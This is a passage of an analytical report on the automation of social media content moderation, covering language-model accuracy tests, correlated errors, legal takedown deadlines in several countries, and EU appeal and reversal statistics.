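Employees described a much worse situation to the *Guardian* in November 2026. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that the AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed legitimate posts. Some teams had lost half their staff, and one employee looking for help with a problem found that whole teams had been disbanded. Even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to get a difficult case corrected.

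These accounts are useful evidence about things that an accuracy test would miss, such as whether anyone remains who can fix an unusual error. They are less reliable on error rates, because staff who deal with complaints see many mistakes and few of the correct decisions, and some may fear for their jobs. Both sides could be right, since a model could make fewer mistakes than the reviewers it replaced while each remaining mistake becomes harder to fix.

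Counts of takedowns have a similar problem. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold rise in the monthly rate. But the group may just have become better known, and the totals don't show how many takedowns were wrongful or which system made them.

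The best-known wrongful bans do not show that language models caused the errors. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, retells the *New York Times*' report on Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business lost accounts with nearly a million followers. Another user, Athenia Rodney, had accounts seized by hackers and then banned over alleged child exploitation material. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts that the newspaper asked about. Meta also claims that its new models outperform human reviewers, but that would be little comfort to these users because the comparison leaves out the older tools.

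The same caution applies to errors during the 2026 elections. In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that the company eventually blamed network security software, which had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. Automation caused the error, but probably not a model applying content rules.

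In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its accounts in favour of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors. Prosecutors replied that the errors had differed between the candidates, which they thought undermined the explanation. The measures Meta listed for the electoral court included, as a safeguard, human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

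Individual cases better show how a mistake affects a user and whether the user can get it corrected. In CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), a Toronto woman told the Canadian Press that she could reach only chatbots after Meta closed her accounts. Her description appears to conflict with Meta's promise that people would handle appeals over disabled accounts, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

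### Independent tests

Majumdar and colleagues ran the most useful recent test outside the companies. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, in four sets of 1,000. Two of the researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows precision, then recall, for three of the sets, using the most detailed instructions.

| Set | Posts that broke the rules | Gemini 3.5 | GPT-5.6 | Gemma 4 | Bluesky's own system |
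|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.7% | 55% / 67% | 31% / 58% | 42% / 67% | 100% / 12% |
| Unlabelled posts similar to moderated ones | 34.6% | 80% / 87% | 72% / 86% | 75% / 88% | flagged none, by design |
| Posts Bluesky had labelled | 83.7% | 88% / 97% | 87% / 98% | 87% / 97% | 83% / 100% |

The fourth set came from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies. It contained no violations, and no model flagged any of its posts.

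Precision falls sharply where violations are rare, because there are many more harmless posts to flag by mistake. Among the random posts, Gemini found about 18 of 27 violations and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. On a platform with 20 million posts a day, that rate would produce 300,000 wrongful flags a day. Posts in a review queue are more likely to be violations than random posts, so the second row is probably a better guide to how a model would perform there. Because the random sample has only 27 violations, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recall is wide, from roughly 48% to 81%.

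Cost also favours using models on the queue. Running the commercial models over all 4,000 posts cost between $17 and $63 for each set of instructions. Gemini cost at most $49, or about 1.2 cents a post. At that price, checking the 200,000 flagged or reported posts on the invented platform would cost about $2,450 a day, compared with $245,000 for all 20 million. Gemma, which anyone can run on their own computers, processed about 49 posts with text and images a minute, compared with two for a person spending thirty seconds on each.

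*GMP* (2026) is a benchmark in which posts can break several rules at once and the rules change. Its results suggest that a platform need not use its most expensive model for everything. The best-performing systems were slow and costly, while mid-sized ones could handle most routine traffic.

Neither benchmark tests whether models make fewer mistakes than working moderators, which is the claim that matters most for Meta. The Bluesky test treated human judgements as the correct answers, so the human error rate was zero by definition. Those judgements also came from researchers, who were not under the time pressure of a moderation queue.

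Levi and colleagues, who work for the advertising-safety company Zefr, compared models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos were in a dozen languages, with about a third in English, and covered drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The reviewers were more accurate than the models.

That result is weak evidence about Muse Spark or other models in use by late 2026, because the test used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and other systems available by early 2025. Professional reviewers had also supplied the reference labels. Advertisers' questions are often simpler than a platform's rules. For example, deciding whether a video shows alcohol requires less context than deciding whether a caption condemns an attack.

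The evidence on performance across languages is weaker. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), model and human labels differed by more than 5% in six of ten languages. The test used answers written by AI systems rather than users' posts. It gives some reason to take the employees' complaints about non-English moderation seriously, but it can't confirm them.

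### The same mistake many times

Two moderation systems with the same average error rate can fail in different ways. Suppose users post 10,000 videos that condemn violence, and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly removed, so that either system makes 500 mistakes on average. If thousands of reviewers make their mistakes independently, the total will usually stay close to 500. A single model that treats all the videos alike will either keep them all or remove all 10,000.

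For *n* posts, an error probability *p* and a correlation *ρ* between the errors on any two posts, the variance of the number of mistakes is:

variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

In this example, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically falls from its average, is about 22 when errors are independent (*ρ* = 0). It rises to about 690 at a correlation of 0.1 and to almost 2,200 at a correlation of 1. Even a weak tendency to make the same mistakes therefore makes large batches of errors much more likely. Human reviewers' mistakes are also correlated, because reviewers share guidelines and training, but the correlation is probably higher when a platform uses one model with one prompt for every case.

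A second check by the same model may add little. If two reviewers each have an independent 5% chance of error, they will both be wrong on about 25 of 10,000 videos, whereas a model that repeats its first answers will be wrong on the same 500 or so both times. This consistency also helps people evade the rules, because wording that gets past the model once may keep working until staff notice.

One advantage of shared errors is that once staff find the cause, they can correct the prompt or model and reverse all the affected decisions together. With 500 scattered human mistakes, they would have to find each one separately.

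There is little direct evidence of how often language models make such errors in moderation. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled its false positives very briefly in the last quarter of 2025. This shows how quickly one fault can spread through an automated system, but Meta did not say whether a language model was involved. Lula's campaign complained of a similar fault in Meta's automatic translation, which had turned comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into "future president".

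A platform could reduce the risk by checking one company's model with another's. In the Bluesky test, Gemma and the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same label for posts that Bluesky had moderated, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules, so a platform could send those cases to a person. Shared mistakes also count as agreement, so the score doesn't show how many errors this check would miss.

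The choice of supplier can also affect which mistakes a platform makes. While Meta used Gemini, it could have made some of the same mistakes as any other platform using that model. Moving to Muse Spark may remove some of those errors and introduce new ones across all of Meta's services at once.

### Other platforms

TikTok is also starting to use language models, but its disclosures don't show how many cases the models have taken from people.

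Bluesky divides the work by type of content. Majumdar and colleagues report that an outside company's software labels pornography, other sexual material, graphic media and self-harm, while human moderators label rudeness, intolerance and threats. The software is the kind of classifier that acts before any human review, and they found that it missed many violations that newer models could catch. Bluesky could use a language model to find more of those posts and still have people judge the threats and insults, which would increase its reviewers' workload.

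## Whether legal removal deadlines drive automation

Companies usually say they automate moderation because software is faster, more consistent or more accurate. Critics of removal deadlines say a platform that has only hours to take down a post, and faces a fine if it is late, can't wait for a person to review it. If the critics are right, governments have helped cause the fall in human review and could reverse part of it by allowing more time.

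### The main deadlines

| Law | What starts the clock | Time limit | Penalty for missing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) | A complaint | 24 hours for obviously illegal content, 7 days for other illegal content | Fines of up to €50 million | The DSA has taken its place |
| EU terrorist content regulation | An order from a national authority | 1 hour | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover for systematic failure | In force; applies since June 2022 |
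| France, Avia law | A notice, or an authority's order for terrorist and child abuse material | 24 hours after a notice, 1 hour after an order | Fines of up to €1.25 million for companies | The Constitutional Council struck the deadlines down in 2020 |
| US, Take It Down Act | A request from the person shown in an intimate image | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation | In force; platforms' duties apply since May 2026 |
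| India, IT Rules as amended in 2026 | An official direction, or certain complaints | 3 hours after a direction, 2 hours after such a complaint | Possible loss of immunity for users' posts | In force, with court challenges pending |
| EU, Digital Services Act (DSA) | A notice or an order | No fixed number of hours | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | In force |

The EU has moved away from fixed removal deadlines for most illegal content. Germany's law took full effect in January 2018, and Austria passed a similar one. The DSA then replaced these deadlines with duties to act "in a timely manner" and "expeditiously". *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a shift away from legally enforceable time limits. The paper also reports that France's Constitutional Council rejected the Avia law on the grounds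 that it is often not obvious whether a post is unlawful, and that such short limits left platforms no time to wait for a judge.

The United States and India have moved the other way. Under the US Take It Down Act, the person shown in an intimate image, or a representative, can send the platform a signed request. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, and the table shows the penalty (FTC, 2026). In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC invites people to report platforms that miss the deadline.

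India's government amended its IT Rules on 10 February 2026. Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, reports that platforms now have three hours instead of 36 to follow official takedown directions, and two hours instead of 24 to act on certain complaints. The amendments also expanded platforms' duties to look for unlawful content themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

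### Orders and notices

When a one-hour deadline follows an official removal order, it may put less pressure on human review than a 24-hour deadline. An authority that orders a platform to remove a terrorist video has already judged the video illegal, so the platform only has to find and disable it. An employee on call could do that in a minute without speaking the video's language. The EU terrorist content regulation also bars authorities from forcing a platform to use automated tools.

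A notice is only an allegation. If a viewer reports the video of the street beating as incitement, someone has to understand the caption, know the relevant law and decide whether the viewer is right. A deadline after a notice therefore limits the time for making that decision. When an order arrives, someone else has already decided, so the deadline mostly limits the time for carrying the decision out.

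How far a removal order can replace a platform's own review depends on who issued it. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, describes two systems in India. The older one requires reasoned written orders and gives the affected speaker a chance to respond, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2015 because of such safeguards. Since 2023, state and federal agencies, including police officers, have also been able to send notices about anything they consider unlawful under any Indian statute. A platform that obeys such a notice without reviewing the content may be relying on one police officer's opinion.

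The number of these notices is small enough for people to process. Between March and July 2026, Indian agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses through a government portal called Sahyog, or roughly 1,950 a day. At one minute per address, each day's notices would take all the platforms together about 32 hours of work, or four eight-hour shifts. The platforms would need more staff than that to cover nights and busy periods, but the three-hour limit alone would not force them to automate the work.

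The Take It Down Act is a less typical case. The request comes from a private person, but a reviewer usually can't tell from an intimate image whether the person shown agreed to its publication. The reviewer can check that the request is complete and identifies the right image, and perhaps notice an obviously false request, but having a week to look at the image would not help much.

### How a deadline affects a review queue

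Suppose a small language team has one reviewer on duty around the clock, who handles an average of *m* notices an hour. An average of *a* notices arrive each hour, and the reviewer takes them in order. In the simplest queueing model, notices arrive at random and the time needed for each one varies randomly around the average. As long as *m* is larger than *a*, the chance that a notice is still undecided after *T* hours is:

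chance of missing the limit = *e*^(−(*m* − *a*)*T*)

With *m* = 12 and *a* = 10, the average notice takes half an hour from arrival to decision. The table shows how often the team misses each time limit, and the hourly capacity it would need to miss that limit on only 1% of notices.

| Limit | Missed with *m* = 12 | Capacity needed to miss only 1% | Share of time the reviewer is then busy |
|---|---|---|---|
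| 1 hour | 13.5% | 14.6 an hour | 68% |
| 2 hours | 1.8% | 12.3 an hour | 81% |
| 3 hours | 0.25% | 11.5 an hour | 87% |
| 24 hours | almost never | 10.2 an hour | 98% |

A 24-hour limit adds almost no cost in this model, because any team that keeps up with its work will meet it. Under a one-hour limit, the platform must pay for a reviewer who spends a third of the time waiting. If the team only has to carry out official orders and needs a minute for each, *m* rises to 60 and the team will practically never miss even the one-hour limit.

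The spare capacity a team needs to meet a given time limit doesn't depend on how many notices it receives. To miss a one-hour limit on only 1% of notices, a team must be able to handle 4.6 more notices an hour than it receives. That is 46% extra for a team that receives 10 an hour, but under 0.5% for one that receives 1,000. Tight deadlines therefore cost much more per notice in languages with few users.

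Notices also arrive in bursts. If an attack pushes arrivals from 10 an hour to 30 for two hours, the same reviewer starts with an empty queue and ends the burst with 36 notices waiting. The last of these waits about three hours. Afterwards the backlog shrinks by only two notices an hour, so it takes another 18 hours to clear. About 160 notices wait longer than an hour, including many that arrive well after the burst, but all are reviewed well within 24 hours.

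Nights are an even bigger problem. A team that works one eight-hour shift a day will miss a one-hour limit for every notice that arrives in the first 15 of the 16 hours it is away. If notices arrive evenly, that is 62.5% of them, however fast the reviewers work. Staffing one seat at all hours takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness, so Meta's three reviewers for Latvian, for example, would be too few.

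A platform that has to meet a removal deadline can hire more reviewers, but it has cheaper options. It can move notices with a deadline to the front of the queue. Reviewers then have less time for posts that software flagged, so the deadline could increase automation even for posts it doesn't cover. The platform can also hide a post first and have someone check it later, or let software make the decision.

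### Why fines can make removal the cheap option

Which of these a platform chooses depends partly on what each kind of mistake costs it. Let *p* be the probability that a post is illegal, *F* the expected penalty for leaving an illegal post up, and *W* the cost to the platform of removing a lawful one. If nobody is available to review the post, removing it is cheaper than leaving it up when:

*p* > *W* / (*F* + *W*)

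If leaving an illegal post up costs a platform as much as removing a lawful one, the platform should remove posts that are more likely than not to be illegal. If the first mistake costs $50 and the second costs $5, it should remove any post with more than about a 9% chance of being illegal. Ten out of every eleven removals right at that threshold would be mistakes.

The expected penalty is usually far below the maximum fine. If the FTC pursues one missed image in a thousand, a fine of $53,088 per violation gives an American platform an expected penalty of about $53 per missed image. German enforcement also looked milder than the €50 million maximum. In July 2019, the authorities fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints about illegal content, not for leaving posts up.

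The deadline matters once the platform can also ask a person. Suppose that a reviewer costs $1 per post and always decides correctly, that the post has a 40% chance of being illegal, and that the other costs stay at $50 and $5. The reviewer's only disadvantage, apart from the dollar, is that the decision may come too late. Using the queue above, the expected costs are:

| Choice | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
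|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up without review | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Remove it without review | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Ask a reviewer | $3.70 | $1.00 |

A short deadline leads the platform to skip human review only when wrongful removals also cost it little. If a wrongful removal costs $5, the platform saves 70 cents under a one-hour limit by removing the post without review, even though the post is probably lawful. Under a 24-hour limit, it saves $2 by asking a reviewer. If a wrongful removal cost $10, removing the post without review would cost $6, and asking a reviewer would be cheaper under either limit.

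The laws do little to deter platforms from removing lawful content. The Take It Down Act protects a platform from any claim over an image it removed in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, according to the Congressional Research Service. NetzDG threatened fines for failing to remove illegal posts but not for removing lawful ones. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned in 2017 that its fines and short deadlines could lead to precautionary censorship. In India, a platform that leaves unlawful content up can lose its immunity. The DSA is more balanced because users can challenge removals, largely at the platform's expense.

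Platforms also have reasons to avoid wrongful removals, since angry users leave and popular posts earn advertising money. It is unclear whether a wrongful removal costs a platform $5 or $500, and the amount probably depends on whether the post belongs to a large advertiser or to a user with few followers. The model shows how deadlines could lead platforms to replace reviewers with software, but it can't measure how often this happens.

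### Automated blocking in Indonesia and India

The best evidence that law can cause automation at scale comes from Meta's counts of content it blocked in one country because of local law, even though the content did not break Meta's own rules. The figures for 2023 and early 2024 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2024*, and those up to the end of 2025 come from its later integrity reports. Sinha gives the figure for 2026.

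| Half-year | Items blocked worldwide under local law |
|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 48 million |
| January–June 2024 | over 149 million |
| July–December 2024 | over 84.6 million |
| January–June 2025 | 35 million |
| July–December 2025 | over 27 million |
| January–June 2026 | 27.1 million |

Indonesia accounts for nearly all of these blocked items until 2026, including over 148 million in the first half of 2024. Most concerned gambling. According to Meta's *Indonesia* page, local law obliged the company to block this content proactively and at scale. In the second half of 2025, only about 24,000 of more than 27 million blocked items, or 0.09%, followed reports from the responsible ministry.

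A removal deadline can directly explain at most a tiny part of the total, because it starts only when the platform receives an order or a notice. Indonesian rules set short deadlines for official requests, but 99.9% of the items had no such request. Meta blocked them because it had a duty to search for them. The total also fell by more than 80% between early 2024 and late 2025. Meta attributes the fall to fewer automated blocks in Indonesia and doesn't mention any change in the deadlines.

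India offers much stronger apparent support for the deadline theory, but the increase in blocking there may also reflect a second rule change. Meta blocked 41,357 items in India in the second half of 2025 and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026, a 130-fold increase. The three-hour limit took effect in February, and the same amendments changed what large platforms must do with automated tools. Platforms previously had to "endeavour" to use these tools, but now they must use them to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed after an official notice.

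Meta says the increase came from this automated matching, not from more government orders, and the official figures support that. Even if all 298,000 addresses sent through Sahyog between March and July had gone to Meta, they would equal only about 5% of the items it blocked between January and June. The periods only partly overlap, and one address can lead to more than one blocked item, but neither fact easily explains so large a gap.

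The volume was also low enough for people to check every match. Meta's blocks in India averaged about 30,000 a day. At thirty seconds each, checking them all would take about 31 eight-hour shifts a day, a small addition to a workforce of thousands. But the rule gave Meta little reason to pay for these checks.

The matching seems to have caught more than the government asked for. Manu Jain of the Indian Youth Congress, the opposition party's youth wing, filed a petition in the Delhi High Court on 25 November listing blocked posts that include birthday greetings and wedding invitations. According to the petition, all they had in common was the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Jain alleges that Meta treats these as keywords (Jha, *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*). Meta says its system detects "100% identical copies".

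Both sides could be partly right. If officials ordered the removal of one post with a photograph of Gandhi, and the software then matched only the photograph, it would also block a birthday greeting that used the same picture. As with the copies of the beating video described earlier, the image would be the same but the post would be different. This is a guess, and it would not explain why posts containing only Gandhi's name were blocked.

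The courts have not settled the matter. Meta argued on 3 December that Jain should first have gone to the company's grievance officer (Hindustan Times, *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts*, 2026). The next hearing is on 18 January. The legal news site LiveLaw has separately challenged the matching rule after Instagram took down its videos about Supreme Court proceedings. The Bombay High Court has indefinitely adjourned another case, about the Sahyog portal (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, 2026).

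Indonesia and India show that a government can get platforms to automate by ordering them to. They are poor evidence about the effect of deadlines, because neither country changed only its time limit.

### Over-removal under Germany's law

Germany's NetzDG would be a cleaner test, since it set deadlines without a general duty to block copies. If its deadlines led platforms to remove posts too readily, lawful posts should have disappeared more often in Germany than in similar countries without such deadlines.

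Truong and colleagues reproduce figures from the Future of Free Speech, a think tank, that allow a rough comparison of Germany with France and Sweden. The think tank collected Facebook and YouTube comments over two weeks in June and July 2023 and had those that later disappeared classed as legal or illegal. Germany's NetzDG, with its 24-hour removal rule, still applied then, while neither France nor Sweden had a comparable rule in force. The last column is the product of the two before it.

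| Country and platform | Comments that disappeared | Lawful share of those | Lawful comments that disappeared, as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| France, Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% | 1.1% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% | 0.5% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% | 11.4% |
| France, YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% | 3.9% |

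On YouTube, lawful comments disappeared nearly twice as often in Germany as in France and three times as often as in Sweden, as one would expect if NetzDG caused over-removal. On Facebook, however, lawful comments disappeared about half as often in Germany as in France. Because the law applied equally to both platforms, it is hard to attribute the YouTube result to NetzDG without explaining why Facebook differed.

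The very high lawful shares are also weaker evidence about deadlines than they seem. A comment may have disappeared because its author or the page's owner deleted it. Many lawful comments, such as spam, also break a platform's own rules. The figures also don't show whether a person or software removed a comment. They are compatible with some over-removal under NetzDG, but they can't establish it, let alone link it to automation.

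An evaluation for Germany's justice ministry found that the law had significantly improved how platforms handled complaints. This is also weak evidence about automation, because platforms can improve complaint handling by hiring people or buying software.

### Why deadlines explain little of the total

Most moderation in the European Union has no direct connection to removal deadlines. Stieffatre's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* cites European Commission figures showing that platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, and very few to remove content reported as illegal.

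The Commission's 99% figure understates the role of the law, because platforms also record illegal content as a breach of their terms. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn and Pinterest say they do this when a post breaks both the law and their own rules. TikTok and Snapchat say that all the actions they take on their own initiative rest on their terms. The database has a field for marking such posts as illegal too, but of the eight large social platforms, only Snapchat used it systematically, in 28.9% of cases. A platform worried about fines could write the law into its rules and then enforce those rules, and the Commission's figure would not show that the law was the reason.

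What prompted each decision is better evidence of whether deadlines drive automation than the rule it applied. In the second half of 2025, the eight platforms reported about 794 million own-initiative measures for breaches of their terms and about 1.2 million measures that followed notices under Article 16 or from trusted flaggers, according to counts collected by Trujillo and colleagues. Notices therefore led to about 0.15% of the combined total. Even if software decided all of those cases, and people would have decided them all under looser deadlines, the deadlines would have raised the overall automated share by only about 0.15 percentage points.

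The share is small on every platform, and X had the highest, at 1.8%. Some of the effect of notices may be hidden, because a notice about one video can lead software to remove a thousand copies, which the platform then counts as own-initiative removals. Those removals might depend indirectly on the law, but the deadline for the original notice would not be why they were automated.

Notices also seem to get more human attention than most other cases. Snapchat reviews all trusted-flagger notices without automated means, and reports that they led to only 407 measures in that half-year. Meta manually reviewed all Article 16 notices except duplicates. If legal pressure were the main reason for using software, one would expect platforms to use it on these notices first. This is an imperfect test of whether deadlines drive automation, however, because the DSA sets no fixed time limit, so notices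 can wait for a human reviewer.

The types of content that software removes are also evidence against the theory that deadlines drive automation. Hatred and incitement were among the main concerns of the German law. Yet in early 2025, software made few of Facebook's EU removals for violence and incitement and nearly all of its removals for spam, which none of these deadlines covers. No government sets a 24-hour deadline for Google Shopping to reject pictures with sale banners, either. Context and volume explain this pattern much better than deadlines do.

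Finally, the timing of the laws does not match the fall in human review. From 2023, the EU replaced national limits such as Germany's with looser duties. Over the next three years, the share of TikTok's worldwide video removals that involved a person fell from 38% to under 3%. India's new limits can't have caused this, because India banned TikTok in 2020. The Take It Down Act's removal duty began in May 2026, after the sharpest part of the fall, although TikTok had a year to prepare for it. The growth in uploads and better or cheaper software are more likely causes.

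### The case for removing content quickly

Even if deadlines have done little to cause automation, their purpose could still be a good reason for it. Truong and colleagues tested how much faster removal would reduce the spread of illegal content. They first measured how long such content stayed online, using about 513,000 statements from 2024 in which five platforms gave illegality as the reason for a restriction. The average delay between posting and restriction, estimated from a fitted curve, was:

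- 6 days on TikTok
- 31 days on Facebook
- 87 days on Instagram
- 136 days on Snapchat
- 286 days on YouTube.

They then simulated a social network of about 10,000 accounts, modelled on real Twitter followers, in which users post messages and share those that are popular, recent or appealing. An illegal message has the same chance of removal at every step, so the fraction still online after time *t* is *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the average delay. With Facebook's average delay of 31 days, 97% of illegal messages are still online after one day, compared with 7% when the average delay is nine hours.

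When the average delay was under nine hours, removal cut the amount of illegal content and the number of people who saw it by around 95% or more, compared with no removal. With an average delay of one day, it cut views and reach by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal hardly affected how much illegal content was in circulation, because users had mostly finished sharing it by then.

The measured delays are probably too long to represent illegal content in general. About 92% of YouTube's statements concerned copyright, where the delay averaged 276 days, compared with 12 days for hate speech. Platforms also file over 99% of their decisions under their own terms rather than as illegal content, so illegal posts that software catches within seconds are mostly missing from the sample. The fitted curve has the opposite effect, because it gives too little weight to posts that stayed up for years.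 The simulation also assumes that users find illegal and legal posts equally appealing, which is unlikely to hold for both a pirated film and a child abuse image.

A legal deadline would remove only part of the delay, because the clock starts when someone sends a notice. Truong and colleagues point out that most platforms already report a median response time of under 24 hours after a notice. If a Facebook post stays up for 31 days and the platform takes the last 24 hours to act on a notice, a one-hour limit would shorten that time by 3%. An early notice about a fast-spreading video would help much more, but most of the delay comes before anyone has told the platform about the post.

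Finding posts sooner means scanning them without waiting for a complaint, which at this scale requires software. Speed is therefore mainly a reason to automate detection, not necessarily the final decision. Truong and colleagues recommend that platforms immediately remove only the obvious cases, and limit how widely doubtful posts spread while someone assesses them. In the queue described above, this would let a reviewer take three hours over a notice without leaving the post to circulate freely.

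That solution can also harm lawful speech. If a news outlet's video of the street beating is hard to find for its first three hours, the outlet may lose most of its audience even if the reviewer clears it. Depending on how the platform treats the temporary limit, it may also have no statement or appeal on record for those hours. But a reviewer still makes the decision, which wouldn't happen under a one-hour deadline with the costs in the earlier example.

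### How much deadlines explain

Legal deadlines probably explain well under 1% of automated decisions on the large social platforms in the EU. Their effect is likely greatest for notices that are in languages with few speakers, or that arrive at night or after sudden events, because a platform with only an hour or two to act has few affordable ways to have people review them. India, which has a two-hour limit for certain complaints, is the best place to look for this effect. To measure it, researchers would need to know when each notice arrived and whether anyone looked at the post before the decision. The EU database doesn't record when notices arrive, and Truong and colleagues want platforms to add this information.

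Laws that require automatic blocking account for much more of the automation, though mainly in two countries. Meta made 27.1 million blocks worldwide under local laws in the first half of 2026. That equals about 16% of the 171.8 million measures Facebook alone took on its own initiative in the EU in the previous half-year. The blocks peaked at almost 150 million in early 2024.

Relaxing these two kinds of law would also have different effects on human review. If Indonesia stopped requiring platforms to block gambling content, platforms would make millions fewer automated decisions, and the human-reviewed share would rise even if reviewers looked at no more posts than before. If India gave platforms a day instead of two hours to judge a complaint, the share would hardly change, but a person might review some posts that otherwise would get no human review.

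## What appeals reveal about decisions nobody reviewed

When software removes a post without human review, the first person to look at the case may be whoever handles the user's complaint. Appeals are therefore one of the few public sources on how accurate unreviewed decisions are. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

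Stieffatre reports that the Commission has used these figures to answer American accusations that the DSA is a censorship tool. In an earlier count, covering TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals and won 35% of the cases. That 35% is a share of the challenged removals, and users leave most removals unchallenged, so it doesn't support the claim in PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* that more than a third of the platforms' decisions were unjustified.

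### Two ways to challenge a decision

Users can contest removals, demotions, account closures and refusals to act on a report, either by complaining to the platform under Article 20 of the DSA or by going to a certified outside body under Article 21.

One of the outside bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit that covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the post and checks the decision against the platform's own rules, with reference to human rights. It then makes a non-binding recommendation.

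Very few cases reach an outside body. According to the Commission, outside bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. If users filed their 165 million complaints to platforms at an even rate over the two years, outside bodies reviewed about one dispute for every 23,000 complaints.

### Who decides the complaints

Article 20 of the DSA bars platforms from leaving complaints to software alone. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), argue that this requires human review of the complaint-handling system but doesn't oblige a person to look at every complaint. They point to the law's preamble, which says that such systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used".

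The article's wording gives less support to that view. Its ban on relying solely on automation applies to "the decisions", meaning the reasoned answers that platforms send to people who complain. If software alone writes an answer, it is hard to see how it meets the requirement, however well staff supervise the system.

The Commission's total suggests that people could take at least a quick look at every contested decision, although Griffin and Stallman also consider human review on that scale impractical. The total averages about 226,000 complaints a day. Spending one minute on each would take around 470 eight-hour shifts a day across all platforms, and spending five minutes would take about 2,350. Meta alone had over 7,900 language reviewers for EU content in early 2025, although many of them also worked on posts from elsewhere.

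Their stronger objection is that overworked reviewers tend to defer to software, so a hurried check may only confirm the original mistake. They would rather have a smaller, better-paid staff examine representative samples and correct the system, with individual human review for people who lose their accounts.

Platforms publish little about which of these approaches they follow. Meta reports that it took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, compared with 9.2 hours for Article 16 notices on Facebook, which it says people review. The difference suggests that software decides many complaints, but Meta could also be handling complaints first, and many may be easier to decide than a defamation claim. Meta has more recently promised that people will decide appeals, but only for disabled accounts.

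HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, draws a similar inference about TikTok and X in *Rights without reach* (2025). It found highly uniform processing times on both services and took this as a sign that the platforms were automating decisions on a large scale without labelling them. This evidence is indirect, and it concerns moderation in general more than complaints.

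Auditors and regulators have found problems with complaint handling too. KPMG's review of the second round of DSA audits lists Article 20, which covers complaint handling, among the obligations that drew the most negative opinions. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions breaches the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Neither finding shows that software alone decides complaints, since a system can also fail because users can't find the form or explain their case.

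### Reversals on each platform

The table shows Meta's EU figures for the first half of 2025 beside worldwide figures for YouTube and TikTok. The YouTube figures are for the later quarter in the comparison with 2020, and the TikTok figures are totals for the first quarter of 2026 from IT-Online.

| Decisions | Number | Complaints | Reversals | Reversals per 100 complaints | Reversals per 100 decisions |
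|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, posts removed | 23.8 million | 2.25 million | 786,000 | 34.9 | 3.3 |
| Facebook, accounts closed | 108.7 million | 3.80 million | 862,000 | 22.7 | 0.8 |
| Facebook, Marketplace listings removed | 10.1 million | 141,000 | 11,600 | 8.2 | 0.1 |
| Facebook and Instagram, business content removed | 10.7 million | 953,000 | 224,000 | 23.5 | 2.1 |
| YouTube, videos removed | 9.46 million | 482,000 | 72,000 | 15.0 | 0.8 |
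| TikTok, videos removed | 184.0 million | not given | 8.84 million | not known | 4.8 |

The services rank differently in the last two columns. TikTok reinstated nearly 5% of the videos it removed, six times YouTube's rate, but without the number of complaints, nobody can tell whether its users complained more often or won more often. TikTok's total may also include videos it reinstated without a complaint.

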